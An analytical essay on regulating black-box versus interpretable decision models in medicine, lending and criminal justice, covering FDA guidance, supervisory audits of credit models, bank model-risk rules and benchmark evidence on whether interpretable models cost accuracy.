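Generative AI makes testing harder still. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, an August 2026 discussion paper that sets no policy, raises the idea of assessing these devices somewhat as medical authorities assess doctors. The agency's reason, quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), is that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large to test a representative sample. Manufacturers would test the finished product, not just the general-purpose model inside it. They would start with benchmarks and then confirm the results in clinical settings, though not always through a prospective trial, according to *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (PYMNTS, 2026).

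The FDA has not decided how well a device must perform to pass. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that the agency might compare a device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with the median clinician, which would be a much easier standard. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for more monitoring afterwards. That would be risky while the agency is still asking how to do the monitoring. Examiners can assume that a doctor who passes will handle unfamiliar cases roughly as other doctors do, but they can't safely assume this about a model. The agency received hundreds of comments on the paper, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026).

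### The exemption for software that clinicians can check

US law also gives manufacturers a reason to make some medical software understandable. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, certain decision-support software is not a medical device at all, so its maker doesn't have to prove to the FDA that it works. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the four conditions:

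1. The software doesn't analyse medical images, signals or patterns of repeated measurements.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision and doesn't replace or direct their judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendation independently, and so not to rely primarily on the software.

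To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that the maker identify the inputs, describe in plain language how the algorithm works and what data it relies on, and report the results of validation studies. The software should also show which facts about the patient were relevant and which were missing.

A short points-based score could easily meet these recommendations, but the exemption doesn't require an interpretable model. The FDA asks for the same background information regardless of how complex the software is or whether it is proprietary, and it lists machine learning among the methods a maker might describe.

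In one of the FDA's examples, a program recommends follow-up options after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. It fails the fourth condition because doctors can't tell which information it uses, whether the validation data were independent and representative, or which variables mattered most for the patient. The FDA doesn't list the algorithm's complexity among its objections, so the maker could try to solve all three problems by disclosing more.

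For a black box, however, the list of important variables would probably come from a feature attribution, and the guidance doesn't require a test of whether the attribution is faithful to the model. A vendor might therefore escape FDA review by adding an explanation that nobody has checked. This would combine the weaknesses of both approaches, since doctors would only seem to understand the model and the regulator would have no evidence of its performance. The FDA could answer that a false explanation doesn't let anyone review the real basis for a recommendation. That seems the better reading of the law, but the agency would first have to discover that the explanation was false.

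The exemption also has limits. Software that analyses medical images, such as chest X-rays, remains a device however interpretable it is. So does software for patients rather than professionals, and software for urgent decisions, because doctors don't have time to review its output. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements against a program that estimates the risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would regulate the same program if it predicted an event within 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't explained where "time-critical" begins.

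The FDA issued this version on January 6, 2026, and corrected it on January 29. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, found it unusual that the agency made such substantial changes without asking for public comment. The FDA's commissioner presented the revision as a way to cut unnecessary regulation.

### The X-ray model that noticed the equipment

Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays, and noticed that it responded to the word "portable" on some of the images. Hospitals often take a portable machine to patients too ill to go to the X-ray department, so the word is a clue that someone is seriously ill, even though it describes the equipment rather than the lungs.

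An extreme, invented example shows how such a model can pass a test at one hospital and fail at another. Suppose the model predicts pneumonia only when the word appears on an image, and always does so then. Hospital A prints the word on its images and hospital B doesn't.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients with pneumonia | 160 | 160 |
| Images marked "portable" | 200, of which 120 show pneumonia | 0 |
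| Pneumonia cases found | 120 of 160 (75%) | 0 of 160 (0%) |
| Correct predictions overall | 88% | 84% |

The model would look quite good in a test on new patients from hospital A. At hospital B it would miss every case of pneumonia, yet its overall accuracy would be only four percentage points lower, because most patients don't have pneumonia. A regulator who asked only for overall accuracy could easily overlook the failure.

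External validation, testing a model on data from places that weren't involved in building it, would catch the problem if the test included a hospital like B, but not if every test hospital printed the same word. It also doesn't show why a model failed. The developer might respond by adding hospital B's images to the training data, and the model could then learn that hospital's quirks as well.

Zech and colleagues traced the problem by mapping which parts of the images influenced the model. These maps are post-hoc explanations, used for auditing as Ghassemi recommends. Rudin counters that an interpretable model would have made the problem obvious. Both methods depend on someone examining what the model responds to as well as counting its mistakes.

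External validation would miss some faults no matter how many hospitals took part. In a well-known case, a neural network learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have endangered them. Records from other hospitals would have confirmed the pattern, since those hospitals treated such patients the same way. Anyone reading a scorecard that subtracted points for asthma would have questioned the subtraction.

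Defenders of performance testing reply that the model correctly predicted deaths under existing care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different decision. A prospective trial of that decision would have exposed the danger. They are right, but the trial would have done so by sending asthma patients home, and only if it included enough of them. Reading the model first is cheaper and safer. It can't replace the trial, because readers notice only what looks odd to them, and a wrong weight on an unfamiliar input may not look odd.

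### Credit, parole and benefits

Babic and colleagues limit their argument mainly to health care because the data are often very complex, mistakes have serious consequences, and medicine has established ways to show that something works without explaining how. They think the argument may extend to other fields with some of these features. Credit and parole decisions can also have serious consequences, but they mostly rely on structured records, and neither field has an equivalent of the clinical trial.

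One obstacle to creating an equivalent is that organisations often see outcomes only for the people they accept. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications and approves 700, and 35 of those borrowers default. The lender knows its default rate is 5%, but has no outcomes for the 300 people it refused. If 10% of them would have defaulted, it turned away 270 people who would have repaid, and if 40% would have, it turned away 180. Its records are the same in both cases, so a test based on them can't distinguish a fairly good model from one that is much too strict.

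A drug trial avoids this problem because researchers follow both the patients who receive the drug and those who don't. Some medical tests do have the problem, since doctors rarely take a biopsy when a scan looks clear, but a missed cancer is usually discovered later. When a lender wrongly refuses a borrower, the mistake never appears in its data.

The lender could get the missing data by approving a small random sample of the applicants its model would refuse. It would lose money on some of them but find out how many good borrowers it was turning away. Parole boards lack the same data, because nobody can observe whether a person still in prison would have committed a crime if released, and few boards would release people at random to find out. Their outcome data are also less reliable, since whether someone is arrested depends partly on where the police patrol.

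Entitlement to a benefit is usually a question of law and fact, not a prediction, so no later event will show whether a decision was correct. But an agency could still test a model by asking experienced officials to decide a random sample of refused claims again without seeing the model's output. Performance testing may therefore be more practical for benefits than for parole, though neither resembles a drug trial.

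Even complete data wouldn't settle what the person affected by a decision is owed. A test result describes a group, so someone refused by a model that is right 95% of the time can't learn from it whether their case is among the 5% the model gets wrong. Patients usually want the same result as their doctors and can refuse a treatment, whereas an applicant and a lender may want different things, and a prisoner can't opt out of a risk score. EU and US law already give many of these people a right to reasons, however well the model performs.

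Babic and colleagues accept part of this objection. They imagine a model that predicts kidney damage to decide who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines. They would use an interpretable model from the outset, even if it were less accurate, and justify the lost accuracy on grounds of procedural fairness. That goes further than Rudin's mandate, which would allow a black box if it performed better. The same reasoning could cover public housing or places on a training course, where accepting one person means refusing another. It fits ordinary lending less well, because a bank can usually approve everyone it expects to repay.

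## Allowing complex models and having supervisors examine them

Banks already have supervisors, officials who can inspect their records, question their staff and ask for tests. Some economists would therefore let a lender use a model that nobody can interpret, and have the supervisor demand the information needed to look for a particular harm. A supervisor who worries about racial gaps in approvals needs different information from one who worries about losses in a recession, and neither has to understand the whole model.

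Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, worked out when this approach is better than restricting lenders to simple models. That depends on how complex the disagreement between lender and regulator is, compared with how complex a good model has to be.

### A lender and a regulator who want different things

In this theory, a lender chooses a formula that turns an applicant's file into a predicted chance of repayment. The lender only wants accurate predictions. The regulator also cares about something else, such as fairness between groups, so its ideal formula differs from the lender's. But the regulator can't examine the lender's whole formula, because it is too complicated or proprietary.

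The regulator can choose between two policies. Under a restriction, the lender may use only a weighted sum of a few variables, and the regulator sets the weights. Under an audit, the lender may use any formula, but must give the regulator a short summary of it, namely the weighted sum of a few variables that comes closest to the formula's predictions. The regulator decides what the weights in the summary must be, and the lender adjusts its formula to match. The lender still controls everything that the summary leaves out:

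audited score = weighted sum set by the regulator + the part of the lender's formula that the summary leaves out

The following invented example is adapted from one in the paper. Borrowers with a credit line secured on their home are more likely to repay in normal times but less likely to in a recession. The regulator worries about recessions, so it wants scores 6 points lower for people with such a line and 6 points higher for everyone else. The four groups below are equally large, and the scores are predicted chances of repayment in percent.

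| Applicant | Lender's ideal score | Regulator's ideal score |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payment, home credit line | 95 | 89 |
| No missed payment, no credit line | 81 | 87 |
| Missed payment, home credit line | 73 | 67 |
| Missed payment, no credit line | 71 | 77 |

The regulator's loss is the average squared gap between the scores in use and the ones it wants. If it can examine or permit only one variable, its options are:

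| Policy | Resulting scores, in the same order | Regulator's loss |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 95, 81, 73, 71 | 36 |
| Simple model that uses only missed payments | 88, 88, 72, 72 | 13 |
| Audit of how scores vary with missed payments | 95, 81, 73, 71 | 36 |
| Audit of how scores vary with the credit line | 89, 87, 67, 77 | 0 |

The audit of missed payments achieves nothing, because the lender's average scores already match what the regulator wants: 88 for people without a missed payment and 72 for people with one. The audit of the credit line shows averages of 84 for people with a line and 76 for people without one, where the regulator wants 78 and 82. Once the lender corrects those averages, every score is the one the regulator wanted.

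A general-purpose explanation tool would have picked missed payments, because they account for more of the variation in the lender's scores. Blattner and colleagues call such a tool an agnostic explainer. They recommend a targeted explainer, which summarises the model using the variables that best capture the disagreement.

### When a restriction is better

Their main result compares two quantities:

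A = the smallest average of (lender's ideal score − regulator's ideal score − weighted sum of the audit variables)²

R = the smallest average of (regulator's ideal score − weighted sum of the simple model's variables)²

The quantity A measures how much of the disagreement the audit can't capture, and R measures how far the best simple model falls short of the regulator's ideal. The regulator does better with an audit if A is smaller than R. In the example, R is 13, while A is 0 for an audit of the credit line and 36 for an audit of missed payments.

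A restriction is therefore better when the disagreement is large and too complicated for a short summary, or when a simple model loses very little. Rudin's mandate applies in the second case. If an interpretable model performs as well as the black box, R should be close to zero and auditing would gain almost nothing. The theorem supports complex models only where simple ones are clearly worse, so it doesn't contradict her proposal.

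If the regulator wants smaller gaps between racial groups, the best audit variables are those that predict which group a person belongs to, even if they barely help predict default. If the lender and regulator differ only in which populations they care about, a complex model needs no audit, at least with plenty of data. For example, a hospital's patients may be older than those the vendor of its screening software had in mind. A flexible formula can be accurate for both old and young patients, whereas a simple one has to compromise between them.

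The theorem makes several assumptions that favour the audit. It assumes that the lender wants accuracy and hides nothing in the part of the formula that the summary leaves out, and that the summary is calculated correctly from the real model. It also assumes that the regulator knows the data well enough to work out its own ideal formula, which it needs to set the weights. A regulator with those abilities could nearly build the lender's model itself, and a less capable one would get less out of an audit than the theorem suggests.

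Regulators could instead wait for bad results and then fine the lender. Blattner and colleagues accept that fines can help but expect them to come late. A high default rate may also reflect a bad economy rather than a bad model.

### The test on credit card data

Blattner and colleagues tested the theory on about 300,000 US credit files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. They had 518 variables for each person and predicted whether the person would default within two years. Their complex model was a large set of decision trees, and their simple model was a weighted sum of five variables. The audits also used five variables. None of the models used race, but the researchers estimated it from names and addresses to measure the gap in approvals between minority applicants and others. They assumed the lender approved everyone whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 85%.

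| Model | Approval gap, in percentage points | Mean squared error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Trees, no rule | 4.5 | 0.093 |
| Trees, agnostic audit | 0.9 | 0.103 |
| Trees, targeted audit | 0.0 | 0.103 |
| Simple model, lender's choice of weights | 1.8 | 0.110 |
| Simple model, regulator's choice of weights | 1.0 | 0.114 |

The trees with a targeted audit had the smallest gap and a lower error than either simple model, but the simple models also removed most of the gap. The paper's introduction understates this by saying the gap fell by only 1.0 points, when in the results it fell to 1.0 or 1.8 points.

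The simple model was also a weak baseline. A weighted sum of all 518 variables had an error of 0.096, close to that of the trees, and a commercial credit score used alone had an error of 0.103. Neither is an ideal alternative, since few people could read 518 weights and the commercial score itself comes from a larger model. Blattner and colleagues repeated the comparison with ten and twenty variables and found the same pattern. They didn't test a carefully built scorecard, which can give different points for different ranges of a variable and so fit curved relationships that a plain weighted sum misses.

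In a second test, the regulator cared only about recessions, while the lender gave them a weight of 20%. The researchers assumed that 50,000 people whom card companies had recently refused would all default in a recession and all repay otherwise. With the lender's weighting, its average error works out at about 0.131 for trees with a targeted audit, 0.142 for a simple model with the regulator's weights, and 0.123 for a simple model with the lender's own weights. The lender would therefore prefer the audit only if the alternative was a simple model with the regulator's weights.

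### Testing the tools that lenders can buy

Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess also worked with FinRegLab, a US nonprofit that tests financial technology, on a study of commercial diagnostic tools. FinRegLab's *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), first published in April 2022, evaluated tools from Arthur, H2O.ai, Fiddler, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI, and several open-source ones.

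A short paper drawn from the study, also called *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, treats transparency in lending as largely a means to other ends, such as preventing discrimination and taking sensible risks. It reports that automated tools could improve measures of fairness by searching a range of less discriminatory models. The search compares the models' results, so nobody has to understand how any of them works. That fits the argument for targeted audits, although the tools have probably changed since 2022.

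Newer research has looked at both the explanations and the models. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, cites two examples from that year. Alonso-Robisco and Carbó showed how to compare the reliability of two methods for ranking the inputs to a credit model. With two colleagues, they also proposed constraining a model's internal logic during training to make it more readable and better at predicting default. If that works widely, supervisors will less often have to choose between a very simple model and a black box.

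### What US supervisors ask banks to understand

US bank supervisors have examined models for years without banning complicated ones. Under their 2011 guidance (SR 11-7), staff who used a model were supposed to be able to question its assumptions when its output didn't seem to make sense. If a vendor kept its model secret, the bank could rely more on testing how the output changed with the inputs and on comparing the model with others. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, a 2021 handbook from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also called for judging whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its use.

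On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance on model risk management, numbered SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC (Management Solutions, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). According to the Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

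The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* emphasizes knowledge of a model's weaknesses more than knowledge of its inner workings. It states, "Effective model use depends on a clear understanding of a model's limitations." To check that a model is sound, a bank may examine the theory behind it. Where that is impractical, the agencies suggest "interpretability measures" or comparisons with other models. A bank that bought its model should try to understand the model's design, data and performance, even if the vendor withholds the code.

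A bank that compares its model with an interpretable one could produce much the same information as Rudin's reporting rule would. But the bank can choose a different check, and it doesn't have to publish the result.

The guidance is also not enforceable. The agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", although they can still act if poor control of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. A bank therefore won't face criticism under SR 26-2 merely because it can't explain its credit model, but it might violate the federal rules on adverse action notices, which are binding.

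The guidance also defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". One wrongful refusal costs a lender little, so supervisors who follow this definition have little reason to look for such mistakes unless there are many.

### Generative AI and the follow-up

SR 26-2 covers conventional machine learning, including the decision trees in the three-lender example. A footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave each bank to choose suitable controls. The guidance would not cover a language model that a bank used to assess loan applications, even though such a model is much harder to understand than a set of trees. KPMG (2026) reported in April that the agencies planned to ask for public comment on AI models, including generative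 and agentic ones.

On November 4, 2026, the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners. It uses the title's term, adopted from a recent executive order, to mean AI in general. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework covers credit decisions and the use of AI agents. Banks may classify a use of AI by its possible consequences, how much authority they give the AI and how closely people oversee it, instead of by its technical sophistication. Under the April guidance, by contrast, complexity in itself raises a model's inherent risk.

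Examiners are not supposed to treat AI as a separate kind of risk, and the framework creates no new expectations for banks. The bank with the language model would therefore still have no specific standard to meet. Schroeder (2026), in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, notes that banks usually follow such documents closely even though they aren't binding. The framework may therefore be influential despite its legal status, but it gives little detail on what a bank must be able to explain.

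Federal Reserve officials have emphasised different effects of AI on borrowers. Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, said that AI can widen access to credit for people on low and moderate incomes, according to *Two Fed Views on AI*. Michael Barr, a governor, warned in November 2025 that AI in credit decisions brings risks of bias and poor explainability, as *Fed Governor Says Central Banks Must Keep Pace* reports. Barr returned to the subject in November 2026 in speeches on inequality and financial stability. On November 18, PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported the Federal Reserve's warning that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending.

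The same rent records might help someone with no credit history get a loan. A targeted audit suits this problem because it would measure how much weight the model gives to records that differ between groups. A readable scorecard would show the weight directly, although someone would still have to check whether it disadvantaged one group.

### Waivers for models that perform better

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues go further than current US guidance by describing when supervisors might accept a model that nobody can fully explain. They reviewed guidelines on models from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States, all issued before SR 26-2. Few mentioned explainability explicitly, but many implied it by requiring managers to understand a model or independent staff to validate it. The Emirates' central bank is the strictest about vendors, since banks must not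 consider a purchased model fit for purpose unless they fully understand it.

The paper suggests that, for important decisions, supervisors could require either inherently explainable models or good enough explanations of black boxes. As a first step towards balancing explainability and performance, they could make developers justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one, for instance by showing how much better it performs in various scenarios. This is close to Rudin's reporting rule, except that developers would give the comparison to the supervisor rather than the public.

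The more far-reaching suggestion is a waiver. A bank could use a complex model that falls somewhat short of the standard for explanations if it performed "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler models. In return, the supervisor could require:

- frequent tests of whether the model gives stable results, including tests by outsiders
- continuous monitoring, better control of data and more human oversight
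- automatic cut-offs that stop the model in extreme conditions
- a plan for withdrawing the model quickly if it turns out to be flawed

The waiver is stricter than Rudin's mandate in one respect, because a small gain in accuracy would not be enough to justify a complex model. But only models that fail the explanation standard would need a waiver. A lender whose feature attributions satisfied the supervisor could keep its tree-based model even if a scorecard performed just as well. The policy therefore depends heavily on the quality of these explanations, which the paper itself warns can be inaccurate, unstable and misleading.

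Pérez-Cruz and colleagues are more cautious about models that help to determine how much capital a bank must hold against losses. They suggest allowing complex models only for some kinds of loans, or setting a stricter limit on how far a model can reduce the required capital. The limit would contain the damage from an unnoticed mistake. It's hard to think of a similar protection for refused applicants, who can't hold a reserve against a model's mistakes as a bank can.

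The paper also concedes that supervisors would need better-trained staff, who may struggle even with inherently interpretable models.

### What the applicant gets from an audit

Critics can reply that a refused applicant learns nothing from an audit. In Blattner and colleagues' theory, the regulator doesn't publish the results. Even if it did, the results would describe how the model treats people on average, and the reason for one refusal might lie in the part of the formula that the summary leaves out. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that the guidelines they reviewed don't explicitly cover a bank's duties to the customers affected by its models, and think such guidelines should.

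An audit can cause an applicant to be refused a loan. In the invented example, the applicant with a missed payment and a home credit line scored 73 before the regulator intervened and 67 afterwards. If the lender requires 70, this person loses the loan because of a change the regulator demanded, and the audit does not require anyone to tell them.

Defenders can answer that people benefit from inspections they never see, as restaurant customers do. An approval gap of 4.5 percentage points means 45 fewer approvals per 1,000 minority applicants than per 1,000 others, and no single applicant could detect it from a notice of reasons. Outside researchers can't easily detect it either. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans for discrimination using a US lending platform's proprietary records. A supervisor can demand such records,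 but an applicant usually can't.

That is a good reason to have audits as well as explanation duties, but not to replace one with the other. The argument also assumes a supervisor with the right aims and enough power. Since July 2026, the main federal regulation on credit discrimination no longer covers unintended effects, so a US regulator has a weaker legal basis for closing the gap that Blattner and colleagues measured in credit card approvals. Other fields may have no comparable supervisor. Colorado, for instance, has funded less than half a staff position to enforce its new act.

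Supervisors could help applicants more directly by sampling adverse action notices and checking whether the stated reasons match what the model computed. Applicants can't make this check themselves because it requires access to the model. SR 26-2 doesn't mention such notices.

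## Does an interpretable model cost accuracy?

An interpretable-model mandate would ban a black box only where an interpretable model performs as well, so an organisation could keep a black box that performed even slightly better. The mandate's reach therefore depends on how often interpretable models match black boxes. That varies by field, and it also depends on how short a model has to be to count as interpretable.

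### Recidivism in Broward County

The best-known evidence comes from Broward County, Florida. ProPublica published records of 7,214 people who received a COMPAS score there in 2013 and 2014, and Angelino and colleagues used the 6,907 records without missing data. They split these into ten parts and tested on each part a rule list that their program had learned from the other nine. They counted a COMPAS score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would face a new charge within two years.

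The rule lists were right for 66.5% of people and COMPAS for 66.0%. The difference, about 35 people in 6,907, is much smaller than the variation from one test to the next. Eight other methods did not differ significantly either, including random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. Even a list that used only age and prior offences did about as well as COMPAS. Dressel and Farid later got a similar result from a weighted sum of the same two inputs.

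The comparison with COMPAS favours the rule lists in two ways. The rule lists were trained on Broward County's own records, whereas experts designed COMPAS for general use, and cutting a ten-point score into yes and no throws away some of its information. The comparison with random forests is fairer because the forests were trained on the same records. But every method received only simple yes-or-no facts about each person, which left little for a complicated model to detect. No method beat a short list on these data, but this doesn't show that short lists predict crime well, because all the methods, including the lists, were wrong about one person in three.

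Angelino and colleagues also tried to predict which of 29,595 people frisked or searched by New York police were carrying a weapon. Only about 5% were, so a model that always predicted "no weapon" would have been right about 95% of the time without finding any weapons. The researchers therefore compared the models on both the share of weapons found and the share of false alarms. Logistic regression and two more complicated methods found more weapons than the rule lists but also raised more false alarms. Whether the rule lists performed as well depends on how many needless searches one would accept to find another weapon.

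### The price of a shorter model

Like the program behind the four-line rule list, programs that build short models usually add a penalty of λ to the training error for each rule or input. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule would have to correct at least 70 predictions on the 6,907 Broward records to earn its place. An invented example shows how much depends on λ:

| | Rules | Training error | Total if λ = 0.01 | Total if λ = 0.001 |
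|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short list | 3 | 33.5% | 0.365 | 0.338 |
| Long list | 8 | 32.0% | 0.400 | 0.328 |

The program would choose the short list at the higher value of λ, the penalty on length, and the long list at the lower value. Whoever sets λ decides how much accuracy to give up for a shorter list. If a short model is a percentage point less accurate than a black box, the gap may come from that choice rather than from a limit on how accurate readable models can be.

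Finding the model with the lowest total is hard because there are so many candidates. The Broward program chose from about 122 conditions, such as "male and aged 18 to 20", which can form roughly 25 billion different lists of five rules and about 500 billion billion lists of ten. By ruling out large groups of lists at once, the program usually found the best list in about a second and took about a minute to prove that no other was better. When the researchers switched off one of its shortcuts, it ran for more than two hours and used up its allotted memory before finishing. Lowering λ also makes the search longer. On the New York data, reducing it from 0.01 to 0.0025 raised the running time from 70 seconds to about 27 minutes.

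Points-based scores pose a similar problem. In the version Rudin describes, each input gets a whole number of points from −10 to 10, and the program balances prediction error against the number of inputs that get nonzero points. With 20 possible inputs, there are 21²⁰ combinations, or about 3 × 10²⁶. Builders often round the weights of an ordinary logistic regression instead, but Rudin warns that this tends to produce inaccurate scores. One medical researcher who worked with Rudin spent months adding, removing and rounding variables by hand before the RiskSLIM program helped.

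A lender subject to a mandate can't show that no good interpretable model exists just by trying a quick method for growing decision trees and getting a poor or unreadable result. Rudin notes that such methods may use 200 conditions where five would give the same accuracy. An exact search can show that no good model exists, but only for one kind of model, one set of conditions and the training data.

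### The Rashomon set

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, offer a general reason to expect accurate simple models. They start from an observation by the statistician Leo Breiman, who noticed that many different models often describe the same data about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crime. The Rashomon set contains every model that comes close to the best one:

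training error ≤ lowest training error + θ

If the best model is wrong for 18% of borrowers and θ is one percentage point, the Rashomon set contains every model under consideration that is wrong for at most 19%. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models under consideration that belong to this set.

The larger the ratio, the more likely a simple model is to be in the set. Suppose 1% of all the models are in the set, and 500 simple models are scattered at random among all the models. The chance that none of the 500 is in the set is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If only 0.1% of the models are in the set, that chance rises to about 61%. Semenova and colleagues prove a theorem about this kind of random scattering, but they concede that nobody chooses simple models at random.

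Their more realistic theorem replaces the random scattering with two assumptions. The first is that for every accurate complex model, some simple model makes nearly the same predictions. The second is that a small change in the predictions causes only a small change in the measured error. Under these assumptions, a large Rashomon set must contain many simple models.

The argument fails if no simple model closely approximates an accurate one. Suppose heavy debt predicts default only among people who have also missed a payment. A weighted sum of the two inputs has to penalise debt for everybody or for nobody, so there may be no weighted sum that closely approximates an accurate model, however many accurate models there are. A two-line rule could express the pattern, so whether the lender finds an accurate simple model depends on which kind it tries.

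The assumption about small changes can fail too. If a lender requires a score of 70, a change from 70.1 to 69.9 turns an approval into a refusal, so two models that give almost identical scores may lead to different decisions for applicants near the threshold. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to check in practice. In the theorems, a "simple" model is one from a smaller or less flexible class, and people may still be unable to read it.

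The theory is more useful as a hint about when to search for a readable model. Organisations can rarely measure the Rashomon set, but they can run several standard methods on their data. If very different methods perform about equally well, as they did in Broward County, the set is probably large, and the search, though harder than running standard methods, is more likely to succeed.

Noise in the data helps to explain why simple models often match black boxes on records about people. A borrower may default after losing a job or falling ill, which no credit file can predict. In noisy data, a very flexible model tends to learn chance patterns that don't recur. Analysts who notice this switch to simpler kinds of model, and a larger share of those models perform about equally well. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues that this is a key reason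 for the match in lending, criminal justice and health care. By the same reasoning, simple models should do worse where the answer is almost certain given the inputs, as when a clear photograph shows a dog.

### Newer tests on tabular data

Most consequential decisions rely on tabular data, which are records in rows and columns, such as credit files. The main interpretable models for such data are now more flexible than a scorecard. An additive model learns a separate curve for each input, such as how risk changes with debt, and adds up the values. People can inspect the curves one at a time, although 50 curves are a lot to inspect.

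In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2024; journal version 2026), Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning methods on 20 tabular datasets. After 68,500 runs, they concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability. This refutes the belief that only black boxes can be accurate, but black boxes could still be more accurate on many of the individual datasets.

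*TabArena* (2025), a continually updated benchmark, has less encouraging results. It includes the explainable boosting machine, a well-known additive model. The figures below are for versions that the researchers tuned and then combined.

| Method | Kind of model | Elo rating | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable boosting machine | Additive | 1,292 | 14.4% |
| LightGBM | Many decision trees | 1,532 | 8.3% |
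| RealMLP | Neural network | 1,569 | 6.4% |

Elo ratings, which come from chess, reflect how often one method beats another, but not by how much. A gap of 240 points means that LightGBM should beat the explainable boosting machine, an additive model, about four times out of five. Improvability measures the size of the margins. On average, the best method for a dataset had 14.4% less error than the explainable boosting machine and 8.3% less than LightGBM. The explainable boosting machine was therefore less accurate than LightGBM, but the difference was far smaller than one would guess from its win rate.

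Black-box models have since improved. Tabular foundation models are large neural networks trained in advance on a huge number of other tables. A lender could give such a network its past cases and a new application, and get a prediction of the outcome without training its own model. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN, one such model, averaged 0.854 across 49 classification datasets, against 0.828 for XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees.

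These networks are also improving quickly. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the technical report on a model released in September, gives the model's improvability on TabArena's 51 datasets as 7.0%, down from 11.0% for TabPFN-3. By November, *TabAbax* (2026), a report on another such model, ranked a network called Kumo-Tabular ahead of TabPFN-3.5 among 99 methods. A scorecard that matches the decision trees a bank uses today may not match the network it wants to buy next year. Unless readable models improve as fast, a mandate that depends on equal performance will cover fewer cases over time.

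Some interpretable models are improving, partly by using components of black-box models. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) replaces the last step of a foundation model with a weighted average of past outcomes. A refused loan applicant could in principle see which earlier borrowers counted most in the prediction. The altered model was right 82.88% of the time on 55 datasets, within 0.2% of the original. But a neural network still determines which borrowers are similar, and that part is hard to interpret. Lawmakers would have to decide whether such a model counts as interpretable.

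*XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network designed to be interpretable. The network outperformed older interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested, which implies that those models had been losing accuracy. It matched black-box models on some datasets but not others.

An organisation that wants a readable model to match a black box should try several methods, because it can't tell in advance which will suit its data. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no predictions, the explainable boosting machine performed slightly better than the rest, but most of the others were so similar that the researchers found no stable ranking. A dataset's size and other measurable properties didn't reliably predict which method would suit it. Decision trees optimised to be small were about as accurate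 as ordinary trees and much shorter, but methods of this kind took far longer to train.

Rudin distrusts published comparisons because journals and conferences often reject papers that report small gains or none, which gives researchers a reason to tune their own method more carefully than its competitors. People who invent interpretable models, including Rudin, have the same incentive. Shared benchmarks such as TabArena reduce the problem, so the additive model's weaker result there is harder to dismiss.

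### Credit: what a small gap means

The evidence on credit is mixed. In 2018 the US credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build a black box to predict default and then explain how the model worked. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed as well as black boxes on FICO's data. A team that included Rudin entered an additive model instead of a black box and won a FICO prize.

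The credit card data that Blattner and colleagues studied show a clearer loss of accuracy, at least for very small models. A weighted sum of five variables was less accurate than their decision trees, but using all 518 variables in the sum closed about four-fifths of the gap. Most of the loss therefore came from using so few variables rather than from the simpler arithmetic. A scorecard with 20 or 30 well-chosen inputs might have fallen between the two sums in accuracy.

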